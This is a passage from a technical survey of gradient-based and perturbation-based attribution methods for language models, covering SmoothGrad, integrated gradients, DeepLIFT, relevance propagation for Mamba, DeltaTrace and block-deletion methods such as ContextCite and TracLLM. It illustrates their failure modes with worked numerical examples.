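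If a single slope is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to average the slopes at many points near the input. *SmoothGrad* (2017) does this for image classifiers by repeatedly adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient each time, and averaging the results. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

The average estimates the gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the model. With Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$,

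$$F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\,[F(x+\varepsilon)],\qquad \nabla F_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\,[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,[F(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon].$$

If $F$ varies within a range of width $D$, the last expression implies that the length of the blurred gradient is at most about $0.4\,D/\sigma$, however chaotic the model is. Its linear range is therefore comparable to the noise level, which the user chooses. The blurred gradient is thus a more sensible guide to a finite change than the raw gradient, although it describes average outputs near the input rather than the effect of one particular replacement.

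The gradient of the blurred loss is hard to estimate. Metz and colleagues point out that each sampled gradient still comes from the unblurred model and can be exponentially large. In the robot experiment, the loss averaged over random seeds looked smooth, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps.

For the logistic map with noise of 0.01 around $x_0=0.3$, the blurred output after 30 steps is almost exactly 0.5 and its slope is almost exactly 0. But the sampled slopes have a typical size of $8\times10^8$ and random signs. Averaging 50 of them leaves an error of about $10^8$, and reducing the error to 1 would take about $7\times10^{17}$ samples. The last expression in the formula gives the same slope from outputs alone, and if we first subtract 0.5 from each output, it needs only about 1,250 samples to reach an error of 1.

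Metz and colleagues recommend such black-box estimates for chaotic systems but warn that they become less efficient as the number of inputs grows. This is a serious problem for text, where every token has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't help. Sarpong and Commey note that only the signed average is the gradient of a blurred model. In the logistic example, the average of absolute values converges to about $7\times10^8$, which is the average steepness of the peaks. A reader could easily mistake that stable number for strong influence.

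*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves that the signed average equals the original gradient plus a series of its higher derivatives, weighted by powers of $\sigma$. These added terms are small only if the noise stays within the linear range. In the example above, the first added term is more than $10^{14}$ times the gradient.

Ni (2023), in *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems*, extends the black-box idea by adding noise at every step and differentiating only the noise's probability density. This avoids the product of Jacobians that can make gradients explode. The method estimates how the noisy system's average outcome responds to a change in its parameters. If the real system has no noise, the estimate has an added error proportional to the noise. Ni tested the method on a one-dimensional map and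 a chaotic network with 51 layers of 9 neurons, both far smaller than a language model.

### Rounding noise

Amplification also affects rounding errors. The logistic map doubles them at each step, so the computation loses about one binary digit of precision per step. Float32 numbers have 24 binary digits of precision. After 30 steps, the computed $x_{30}$ is therefore unrelated to the true one, and its gradient is for a different trajectory produced by rounding errors.

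Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for such effects in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by nudging an embedding and measuring the change in the final hidden vector. They describe three regimes. The smallest nudges changed nothing because rounding erased them. In Llama with float32, this threshold was near $10^{-10}$ in every direction they tried. For intermediate nudges, rounding errors dominated the response. When nudges were as large as 0.1, the response followed the Jacobian and was greater in directions with larger singular values. Lower precision moved the boundaries between these regimes towards larger nudges.

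They call the middle regime chaotic and report average sensitivities in the millions. Those figures come from dividing small jumps in the output by far smaller steps in the input. The total drift across a whole sweep was at most about 0.015 in their summary table, and most steps produced no change at all. Backpropagation avoids this error because it never subtracts two nearly equal outputs. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615, about as much growth as nine steps of the logistic map. One finite-difference measurement gave a value above 900, which is impossible for the exact function, and averaging 100 noisy runs brought it down to about 600. Averaging works here because the noise comes from rounding and the underlying slope is moderate.

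A finite-difference check of a gradient needs a step large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate and small enough that the model's response stays approximately linear. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, shows both limits in Qwen2.5-0.5B with float64 arithmetic. As the step shrank, the error first fell in proportion to the square of the step, then rose again below about $3\times10^{-6}$. The best step gave relative errors of a few parts in a billion. As amplification grows, the upper limit on the step falls until no usable step remains.

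Jones also repeatedly fed the model the average embedding of its predicted next token, which can produce true chaos. Changing only how the computer grouped requests into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic runs, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Ordinary generation is a different system because it feeds back one chosen token (see "Influence that passes through generated text").

### Evidence that transformers respond linearly

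The best direct measurement of a single pass through a transformer found a linear response. Jaca and colleagues started with a cluster of slightly different vectors around one token's embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tracked the differences through the layers. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank towards the end. Where they levelled off, their size scaled as a power of the initial size $r$, with a fitted exponent of $0.993\pm0.007$. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the initial change exactly doubles the response, as a gradient predicts. Results for Phi-4-mini were similar.

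For very small $r$, the line flattened at about $4.9\times10^{-4}$, the spacing between neighbouring float16 numbers from 0.5 to 1. Rounding, not a failure of the gradient, therefore caused the departure from linearity at that end.

This is good evidence that layers can amplify a difference and still respond to it linearly. It also counts against the idea that gradients in trained transformers are meaningless even for tiny changes. But it doesn't show where the linear range ends. The logistic map also gives an exponent of 1 for changes well below $10^{-9}$, and its linear response breaks down only above that size.

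In their generation experiments, Jaca and colleagues kept the changes small enough to stay within the linear region ($r=0.00035$ or $0.0004$), because flipping the first generated token would have defeated their purpose. Replacing a word may well flip that token. If, for example, two embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, replacing one with the other is a change about 2,500 times as large as theirs. The fitted exponent also describes the size of a difference in the middle layers, whereas an attribution score must give the sign and size of the effect on one output, often from a token thousands of positions away.

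*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger changes. It took the vector of one reasoning token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and scaled it down in stages to zero. Over eight solutions to school mathematics problems, the median drop in the answer's log-likelihood stayed within about 10 per cent of the gradient's prediction. In a comparison of rankings, the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest gradient scores overlapped by 72 per cent with the tokens with the largest measured effects, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance.

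These results from finite changes are encouraging for gradients, but the 10 per cent figure covers only the quarter of cases with the largest actual effects. This excludes tokens with a huge gradient and a small effect, which are the errors this section is about. A median can also hide large errors in individual cases. The ranking test had no such filter, and more than a quarter of its top tokens were wrong. The reasoning chains were also short, at most 512 tokens. Finally, erasing a token's vector at one layer does not remove the information that earlier layers had already passed from that token to later ones.

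Other researchers trust raw gradients less. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) says they may be an unreliable guide to the effect of changing a neuron because of gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary erratically between nearby inputs. The paper instead uses gradients with modified propagation rules, a family of methods that the next section covers.

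## Integrated gradients and methods that propagate finite changes

A single gradient can miss a change that occurred earlier on the path from the baseline, as with the stored bit, or predict a change that the output's range makes impossible, as with the logistic map. Integrated gradients addresses both problems by averaging the gradient over the whole line from baseline to input. A second group of methods uses a single backward pass but replaces the derivatives of some operations with slopes that describe finite changes. Most of these methods guarantee something about the sum of the scores, but this constrains the individual scores much less, and they can still be badly wrong over long distances.

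### Why the integral recovers the difference

Take the tanh memory from "When a small gradient hides a real influence", which stores the sign of its first input $x_1$, and read its state 20 steps after that input. Moving $x_1$ from −1 to +1 moves the state from −0.9575 to +0.9575, a difference of 1.915. The gradient is about $3\times10^{-16}$ at both ends of this path and $2^{20}$, or about a million, at the midpoint $x_1=0$. The average slope is 0.96, and neither number is anywhere near it. Still,

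$$\int_{-1}^{1}\frac{\partial h_{21}}{\partial x_1}\,dx_1=h_{21}(1)-h_{21}(-1)=1.915,$$

because adding up a slope along a path gives the change in height. The gradient is enormous only over a very short stretch. About 96 per cent of the change happens while $x_1$ crosses a window five millionths wide. An output with a limited range cannot keep climbing at such a rate. If it climbs steeply many times, as in the logistic map, it must also fall, and the positive and negative slopes cancel.

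### Fifty steps or fifty-one

A computer samples the gradient at a limited number of points and lets each one stand for a stretch of the path. With points at the middle of equal intervals, the tanh memory gives these results:

| Steps after the first input | 50 midpoints | 51 midpoints | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0019 | 40.2 | 1.915 |
| 20 | $3\times10^{-11}$ | 41,121 | 1.915 |

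Fifty midpoints miss the spike because none of them falls at the centre of the path. With fifty-one, one midpoint does, and its gradient of $2^{20}$ is applied to one fifty-first of a path of length 2. The sampling rule matters as much as the number of samples. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula samples the end of each interval instead of its middle, so fifty steps include the centre and give 41,943, while fifty-one miss it and give almost nothing.

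An even grid needs about two million points to resolve this spike. Each additional step of distance halves the width of the window and doubles the number of points needed. More generally, if differences grow at an average rate $\lambda$ per step, the number of points needed can grow like $e^{\lambda n}$, the same factor that shrinks the linear range.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound on this error for a sum with $m$ steps:

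$$\text{error}\le\frac{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2m}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the displacement from one end of the path to the other and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along it. For the tanh memory $L$ is about $10^{12}$, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take roughly $2\times10^{13}$ steps. The bound is very pessimistic here, but it correctly links the error to a gradient that varies quickly along the path. The same paper notes that changing the spacing of the points leaves the exact integral unchanged. A program could therefore repeatedly halve the interval in which the output changes and place its points there. It would find the spike after about 20 halvings.

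Many networks need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examines an image classifier for which the scores summed to within 1 per cent of the output difference with eight steps, the fewest tested. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was "highly nonlinear". That system is the closest of their examples to a long recurrent memory, but their sample sentence had only five words.

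They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the output difference and adding steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. In the example above, both wrong answers fail this check.

With several inputs, though, the errors can cancel. Suppose one tanh memory supports an answer and a second opposes it, so the output is the difference of their states, and the first input to each moves from −1 to +1. The correct scores are 1.915 and −1.915. Fifty midpoints give almost 0 for both, and fifty-one give 41,121 and −41,121. Both wrong results pass the check because their scores sum to 0, which is the true output difference. Running the method again with a different number of steps and comparing the scores token by token would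 expose the problem.

Attribution rankings can stay stable while the values are inaccurate, as *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) showed in controlled examples. The paper used a relative of integrated gradients to explain how uncertain two language models were about medical questions, averaging over 512 sampled points per question for one model and 3,072 for the other. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which looked for the prompt features that lead a model to classify a text as an evaluation, used 50 steps.

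*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) makes the sum exact at any number of steps by crediting each step with the observed change in output across it and ignoring the gradient. Four steps then give the same total as 64, and a step where the gradient is large but the output doesn't change gets no credit. Nguyen uses this to divide a probability among layers, so there is only one number to credit at each step. Dividing a step's change among thousands of tokens would again require the gradient at the sampled point. The total would still be correct by construction, so it could no longer be used to check whether the sampling had missed something.

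### Exact scores can still be enormous

Suppose the first input to the tanh memory is the difference between two pieces of evidence, $x_1=a-b$. Both are absent in the baseline and both have strength 1 in the real input. On the straight line between these points, $a$ and $b$ grow together, so $x_1$ stays at 0, exactly where the gradient is $2^{20}$. Integrated gradients therefore gives

$$A_a=+1{,}048{,}576,\qquad A_b=-1{,}048{,}576 .$$

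These numbers have no sampling error, and they add up to the true output difference of 0, as completeness requires. But removing either piece of evidence alone changes the state by only 0.96. Completeness limits the total to the range of the output but doesn't limit individual scores that cancel.

The scores stay large even when the balance is only approximate. If $b$ has strength 0.99, the scores are about +96 and −95, although the state stays between −1 and 1. An auditor who sees two opposite scores near 100 in size that add up to about 1 should suspect that the path ran through a region of strong amplification.

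Even moderate scores depend on a convention. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with an input of $(1,3)$ and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which introduces the inputs one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. This is a good reason to choose it over other paths, but the model doesn't follow any such path when it processes text.

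### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They concede that zeros are not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the limiting case of an unimportant word. They also suggest checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues found that this baseline distorted the integral in LLaMA-3.2. For the prompt in which "liberal" depended mainly on "Columbia", integrated gradients gave too much weight to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia". At the start of the path, when the embeddings were about 1 per cent of their full size, the gradients were large, concentrated on the first few positions, and fell roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to the attention sink. At intermediate points, function words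 such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The map resembled the ordinary gradient only near the end of the path. So a token's score mixes its effect on the real prompt with the model's behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training.

Liu and colleagues' scoring may have exaggerated the distortion. Normalisation magnifies perturbations of short vectors, which probably explains part of the large gradients near zero. It also removes any perturbation along the vector itself, which is the direction the path takes from a zero baseline. Some of the magnified part should therefore cancel in the usual signed score, which sums gradient times displacement over all coordinates. Liu and colleagues instead scored each token by the length of its vector of coordinate scores. Lengths are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and they do not sum to the output difference. Their diagnosis of the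 path still looks right. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) supports it with a result from training, reporting that replacing tokens with zero vectors frequently made gradients explode and that replacing them with the average embedding prevented this.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares four baselines for the RoBERTa model: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. All four leave RoBERTa's special markers unchanged, so those markers score zero. The paper also describes Sequential IG, which uses a separate baseline for each word, in which only that word is masked. By completeness, the word's score is exactly the effect of masking it, which could be computed with two runs of the model and no integration.

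Every part of the input that the baseline changes receives a share of the credit. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* used a baseline that set the entire prompt to zero, including the instructions, and afterwards set the instructions' scores to zero to isolate the text of interest. The remaining scores are still shares of a total that includes the effect of the instructions. Keeping the instructions in the baseline would have isolated that text more directly.

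Real text can also serve as a baseline. Achara and colleagues used other medical questions, cut or padded to the same length, and averaged over many of them. They warn that cutting or padding a reference question may change the model's output on it. If it does, the scores can add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs even though part of that difference comes from the cutting or padding.

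Integrated gradients has a different problem when the output is flat along the path. Pramanik and colleagues object that the method depends heavily on the baseline and path. A unit that outputs $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$ illustrates this. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\,0.5)$ the output is 0 throughout, so both inputs score 0. From the baseline $(2,2)$, the same inputs score −0.8 and −1.2, because their low values switched the unit off. Neither result is wrong, so a word that switches off part of a model may look irrelevant from one baseline and important from another.

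Training can supply a better baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text in which random tokens had been replaced with a mask token. This training teaches the model to treat the mask as a missing token, whereas an ordinary next-token model gets no such training with zeros or padding. This convincingly answers the objection that no meaningful baseline exists, at least for models trained this way. It does not settle the choice of path, because Steerling-8B was trained on tokens that were either masked or intact, and the points in between are mixtures of two embeddings. For this model, comparing the two endpoints directly is better justified than integrating between them.

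### Slopes for finite changes

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids the path altogether. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, and records every intermediate value in both runs. On the way back it replaces the derivative of each activation function $f$ with the slope of the line joining the two recorded points:

$$\frac{f(z_1)-f(z_0)}{z_1-z_0}.$$

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's basic rule is ordinary backpropagation with secant slopes in place of derivatives, which are tangent slopes.

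The tanh memory shows why this can work over long distances. With first inputs of −1 and +1, the two runs have opposite states, so the secant slope from one state to the next is $h_t/h_{t-1}$. The factors are 1.19, 1.04, 1.01 and then almost exactly 1. Multiplied together, they telescope:

$$\frac{h_1}{x_1}\cdot\frac{h_2}{h_1}\cdots\frac{h_{21}}{h_{20}}=\frac{h_{21}}{x_1}=0.9575 .$$

Multiplying by the displacement of 2 gives 1.915, with one backward pass and no grid. The method works equally well on the logistic map when $x_0$ moves from 0.3 to 0.4. The product of 30 secant slopes is about −1.7, and multiplying it by the displacement of 0.1 gives the correct output change of −0.17. The product of the derivatives, by contrast, is $5\times10^8$.

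Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule fails for such discrete gradients. For a chain of single numbers it holds exactly, because the intermediate differences cancel, as they did above. Trouble starts when an operation combines several inputs and the method has to divide its change among them. Their paper compares two networks of this kind:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big),\qquad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big).$$

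The two networks give the same output for every input. At $(3,1)$ with a zero reference, DeepLIFT scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend partly on how the computation is written, but an auditor rarely sees this inconsistency because they usually have only one version of a model. Sarpong and Commey add that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree only under certain assumptions and in the limit of small changes.

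### Relevance propagation and decomposition in Mamba

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer as relevance. Its conservation axiom requires the relevance in every layer to sum to the same total, which is meant to keep relevance from artificially growing or shrinking on the way back. AttnLRP extends LRP to attention.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted it to Mamba. They started from gradient × input, looked for the operations that break conservation, and found three. For each, they treat part of the computation as a constant during the backward pass:

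| Operation | Why gradient × input breaks conservation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, $y=x\,\sigma(x)$ | The slope includes a term from $\sigma$ changing with $x$ | Hold $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| State update, $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$ | $A_t$, $B_t$ and the output weights depend on the input | Hold all of them constant |
| Output gate, $y=z_Az_B$ | Both factors depend on the input, so relevance doubles | Hold half of the product constant |

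If both factors at the gate are proportional to $x$, increasing $x$ by 1 per cent raises their product by about 2 per cent, so gradient × input gives twice the output. In a chain of 20 such gates without residual connections, the total would be about a million times too large. After the repairs, the program only needs to compute gradient × input. In tests with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the relevance then came close to the output score, and they attribute the remaining difference to constant bias terms.

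The SiLU rule is closely related to DeepLIFT. Because SiLU is 0 at 0, the constant $\sigma(x)$ equals the secant slope from 0 to $x$. MambaLRP therefore uses a reference point of zero here, much as gradient × input does, without running the model on a reference text.

Holding the state update constant keeps an early token's relevance from exploding within a layer, because the relevance then fades only with the decay factors. The larger drawback is that the method assigns a token no relevance for changing those factors. Suppose a section break writes nothing to the state but makes a layer keep only a tenth of a stored value of 5. Without the break, the layer would have kept the whole value, so the break changed the state by −4.5, but MambaLRP assigns it no relevance for this change. Headings and separators in a long document may matter mainly in this way.

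In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) split Mamba's forward computation into one vector per earlier token. Unrolling the recurrence turns each position's output into a sum over earlier inputs, each multiplied by the decay factors applied since it arrived. One obstacle is that a Mamba layer mixes a few neighbouring tokens before it applies SiLU, and SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of SiLUs. For two contributions of 1 each, SiLU of the sum is 1.76, while the sum of SiLUs is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, and applying SiLU to each contribution separately gave the smallest error. They also trained a Mamba variant without this activation, for which the decomposition is exact.

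"Exact" here means the pieces add up to the layer's real output. LaTIM uses the decay factors and gates from the original run, so it misses the effect of the section break, as MambaLRP does.

### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, apply secant slopes to whole language models, including those with Gated DeltaNet layers. They use fixed-response scoring and run the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with every token under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. They then divide the difference $\Delta F$ between the response's two log-probabilities among the studied tokens in one backward pass, where integrated gradients would need dozens. On Qwen3-8B, 16 test examples took about 11 seconds in total.

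Each kind of operation needs a rule that turns changes in its inputs into its exact change in output. In attention, both the weights $P$ and the value vectors $V$ differ between the runs. With a bar for the average of the two runs,

$$\Delta(PV)=\bar P\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar V .$$

The averages come from splitting the joint term $\Delta P\,\Delta V$ equally between the two changes. This is a convention, like giving each factor of $a\times b$ half the credit.

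For the softmax, Liang and colleagues use the logarithmic mean of a token's two attention weights:

$$\ell_i=\frac{p_{1,i}-p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i}-\ln p_{0,i}} .$$

In the earlier example, a head scored a payment clause 10 and a delivery clause 0, and the derivative of its weight on the payment clause was $4.5\times10^{-5}$. If the scores are swapped in the reference run, DeltaTrace's slope for the same weight is 0.05, about a thousand times larger, and its rule reproduces the weight's full change of almost 1. DeltaTrace can therefore credit words that determine where a head attends, even when attention is saturated.

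In Gated DeltaNet, the memory, keys, values and gates may all change at once. Liang and colleagues write the change at each step as a sum in which every term contains one change, multiplied by values from one run or the other. For the fading gate, this gives

$$\Delta(\alpha_tS_{t-1})=\alpha_{t,1}\,\Delta S_{t-1}+S_{t-1,0}\,\Delta\alpha_t,$$

where the second index is 1 for the original run and 0 for the reference. They then swap the roles of the two runs and average the results over the layer. The second term is what MambaLRP and LaTIM leave out. For the section break, it gives $5\times(0.1-1)=-4.5$, the correct change.

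The conservation proof follows the backward pass. If $m_v$ is the slope that arrives at an operation's output $v$, and the matrices $D_j$ turn the changes in its inputs $u_j$ into the change in $v$, then

$$m_v\cdot\Delta v=\sum_j m_v\cdot D_j\,\Delta u_j=\sum_j\big(D_j^{\mathsf T}m_v\big)\cdot\Delta u_j .$$

The left side is the credit assigned to the output, and the right side is the credit passed to the inputs. Repeating this for every operation carries $\Delta F$ back to the embeddings. Each token's score is its slope times the change in its embedding, and the scores add up to $\Delta F$.

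This proof about the total is sound, but the scores are still shares of a joint effect, so they do not predict what happens when someone masks one passage and leaves the rest. The scores also depend on the reference, and a long run of end-of-sequence tokens is unusual text. Liu and colleagues tested a different replacement and avoided end-of-sequence tokens where they could, because such tokens can act as attention sinks.

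### Can products of secant slopes grow?

In a chain of single numbers, the product of secant slopes equals the total change in output divided by the change in input. If the output has a range of width $D$ and the input changed by $\delta$, the product is at most $D/\delta$, however long the chain is. This bound explains the good behaviour in the tanh and logistic examples, where $\delta$ was large.

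The route through a Gated DeltaNet memory also cannot amplify a change if the keys have length one. Combined over one step, DeltaTrace's rules carry a change in the old memory to the new one through the layer's ordinary transition matrix, taken from one of the two runs. With such keys, that matrix cannot stretch a signal, and neither can the average of two products of such matrices. The routes through gates and keys are less restricted because their slopes contain the memory's contents, and layers above can also amplify the signal.

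DeltaTrace fails on balanced evidence, as integrated gradients does. In the earlier example with $x_1=a-b$, the memory's state is 0 in both runs. When two values are equal, the secant slope is undefined, so DeltaTrace uses the ordinary derivative. The slopes double at each step, and the scores are again +1,048,576 and −1,048,576. With $b$ at 0.99, they are again about +96 and −95. $D/\delta$ is still large when the difference between the runs is small.

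This can happen more easily in a state with thousands of dimensions. Conservation fixes only the product of the slope vector with the change that occurred, so the slope vector can be very long in other directions. An individual token may have moved the state in one of those directions while other tokens moved it back. Liang and colleagues do not prove a limit on the size of the slopes. It is also unclear how often tokens' effects nearly cancel in this way when trained models process long texts, although contracts with conflicting clauses seem a likely place to look.

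If the sum of the absolute scores is much larger than the size of $\Delta F$, large scores are cancelling. The scores may still be correct, because in a linear model two large opposing contributions can both be real. Masking one of the two passages and running the model again would show whether they are.

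## Perturbation methods on long inputs

An auditor can measure what a passage contributed by deleting it and running the model again. This measures a finite effect, so it doesn't depend on a backward signal remaining usable over a long distance. The main drawback is the number of runs required. Most of the methods below use fixed-response scoring. The running example is a document of 100,000 tokens cut into 128 blocks of about 780 tokens each.

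### One block at a time

Leave-one-out takes 128 deletion passes here, plus one pass on the whole document. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce this computation.

The simplest way to reduce the computation is caching. In a causal transformer, deleting block 60 of the input does not change any vector in blocks 1 to 59, so the program can store the keys and values for those blocks and reuse them. This saves about half the arithmetic in theory and gave a speedup of about 1.6 times in practice. A recurrent layer allows the same saving if the program stores the layer's state at the start of each block.

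AttriBoT can also work hierarchically. In the running example, it might delete each of 16 eight-block groups in turn, keep the two groups with the largest effects, join them into a short document, and then delete each of their 16 blocks in turn. This takes 32 deletion passes, but half of them run on a text one-eighth as long, so the total computation is equivalent to about 17 full-length passes.

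The shortcut assumes that a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects. The two had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. This supports the shortcut for texts where each fact appears once, but it is weaker evidence for contracts, which often restate their terms.

Finally, a smaller model from the same family can score the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a 0.94 correlation with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Combining these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. But an auditor may be looking for a quirk that only the large model has, so it is safer to choose candidates with the small model and then test them on the large one. The 8-billion model's ten highest-ranked passages included 85 per cent of the passages with unusually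 large effects on the 70-billion model.

### Halving the text

If a single passage is responsible, a search can find it in far fewer passes:

1. Delete the first half of the document and score the response.
2. Restore it, delete the second half and score the response again.
3. Choose the half whose deletion lowered the probability more, split it in two, and repeat with these smaller pieces.

Seven rounds reduce 128 blocks to one, so the search takes 14 passes plus one for the unchanged text.

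The search fails on the contract that states its payment date twice. If the copies are in different halves, deleting either half leaves one copy in place, so neither deletion has an effect. Two randomly chosen blocks fall in different halves about half the time. If both copies are in the same half, the search continues within that half until a later split separates them, and then it fails the same way.

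A different failure occurs when the answer needs several passages together. If the invoice date is in one half of the input and the 30-day term is in the other, deleting either half can destroy the answer. A search that follows only one half then finds only one of the two clauses, while following both takes up to 26 passes. Passages with opposing effects can be harder to detect. If one clause raises the response's log-probability by 2 and another in the same half lowers it by 2, that half appears irrelevant.

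Keeping passages instead of deleting them reverses the first two failures. Either copy of the date is enough on its own, but neither the invoice date nor the 30-day term is. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that gives the model one passage at a time. It needs as many passes as leave-one-out, but the passes together process only about one document's worth of text. On documents averaging 11,000 words, it took 4.2 seconds per document, compared with 192 for leave-one-out.

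### Random subsets and random orders

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many passages at once, keeping each with probability 1/2. It computes the probability $p$ of the stored response for a number of these random subsets, then fits a linear model that predicts $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which passages were present. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

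In one example, running the model on 32 subsets of a 98-sentence document was enough because only a few sentences mattered. Ordinary regression would have needed at least 98 runs. In theory, the number of runs needed is proportional to $k\ln d$, where $d$ is the number of passages and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 128 passages to 16,384 would therefore only double the number of runs if $k$ stayed the same.

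Random subsets can detect duplicates because some of them leave out both copies. For the function $\min(1,a+b)$ from the background section, the best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 0.5. Like integrated gradients, it gives the same weights to the factors of $a\times b$, so the weights don't distinguish duplicates from factors of a product.

More copies make detection harder. With $m$ copies, each copy's weight is $2^{-(m-1)}$, because a copy matters only when all the others are absent. If a contract states its date in ten places, the chance that any of 32 subsets omits all ten is only about 3 per cent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear fit to fail in such cases and suggest checking its predictions on extra subsets. Those subsets should delete much more than half the text, or they too will nearly always contain the date.

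Shapley scoring handles repetition better. It adds the blocks to an empty document in random order and records how much the output changes when each one arrives:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-f(B_\pi)\big].$$

Here $B_\pi$ is the set of blocks that come before block $i$ in the order $\pi$. Ten copies each receive 0.1, compared with about 0.002 from the linear fit. An exact calculation for 128 blocks would cover $2^{128}$ subsets, so in practice programs sample orders. Each order takes 128 passes, so 20 orders take 2,560.

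TracLLM reduces this computation with a guided search. It divides the document into more than $K$ groups, scores the groups, keeps the best $K$, splits each in two, and repeats until every remaining group is a single block. With $K=5$ and 128 blocks, it scores 8 groups in the first round and 10 in each of the next four. Scoring with 20 orders therefore takes 960 passes, many on short texts. On the 11,000-word documents, the full method took 404 seconds, while direct Shapley scoring with 20 orders took 1,876.

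The search scores combinations of groups, so two copies in different groups do not hide each other. Wang and colleagues prove that if $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages, the search finds all of them when any one is enough to produce the answer or when the answer needs them all. A contract that states the invoice date twice and the 30-day term once meets neither condition, because the answer needs the term and either copy of the date.

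TracLLM also averages only the largest 20 per cent of a group's recorded changes. With five copies of a passage, each is added first in about a fifth of the orders, so each scores about 1 instead of 0.2. This makes the copies easier to find, but their scores now add up to about 5 when the output changed by only 1. The scores are therefore useful for ranking passages but not for dividing credit among them.

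### Extending the context backwards

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with the text just before a predicted token and extend it backwards. At each context length $c$, they measure how far the prediction is from the one made with the full context:

$$D_c=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot\mid\text{full context})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\text{last }c\text{ tokens})\big].$$

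A token's score is the drop in $D_c$ when the context is extended to include it. One run from a given starting point gives predictions for every later token, so covering all the predictions for a document of $N$ tokens takes $N$ runs. Moving the starting point $k$ tokens at a time divides the number of runs by $k$.

Unlike deleting text from the middle, this leaves no gap, but the model must be able to handle text that starts at an arbitrary point. The GPT-2 and GPT-J models in the experiments could do this.

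The score measures what a token adds to the text after it. If a contract states its date on pages 2 and 90, page 90 gets all the credit. If the answer needs both pages, page 2 gets the credit, because adding it to page 90 completes the evidence.

The table compares the designs for 128 blocks, leaving out passes on the unchanged text. The cost column counts only document tokens and assumes no caching. The last two columns assume that the two passages are far apart.

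| Design | Passes | Cost in full-length passes | Either passage is enough: early, late | Answer needs both: early, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 128 | 127 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| AttriBoT, 16 groups, keeping 2 | 32 | 17 | both missed | 1, 1 |
| Halving, one branch | 14 | 12 | both missed | one found |
| One block alone | 128 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| ContextCite, 32 subsets | 32 | 16 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
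| Shapley, 20 orders | 2,560 | 1,290 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
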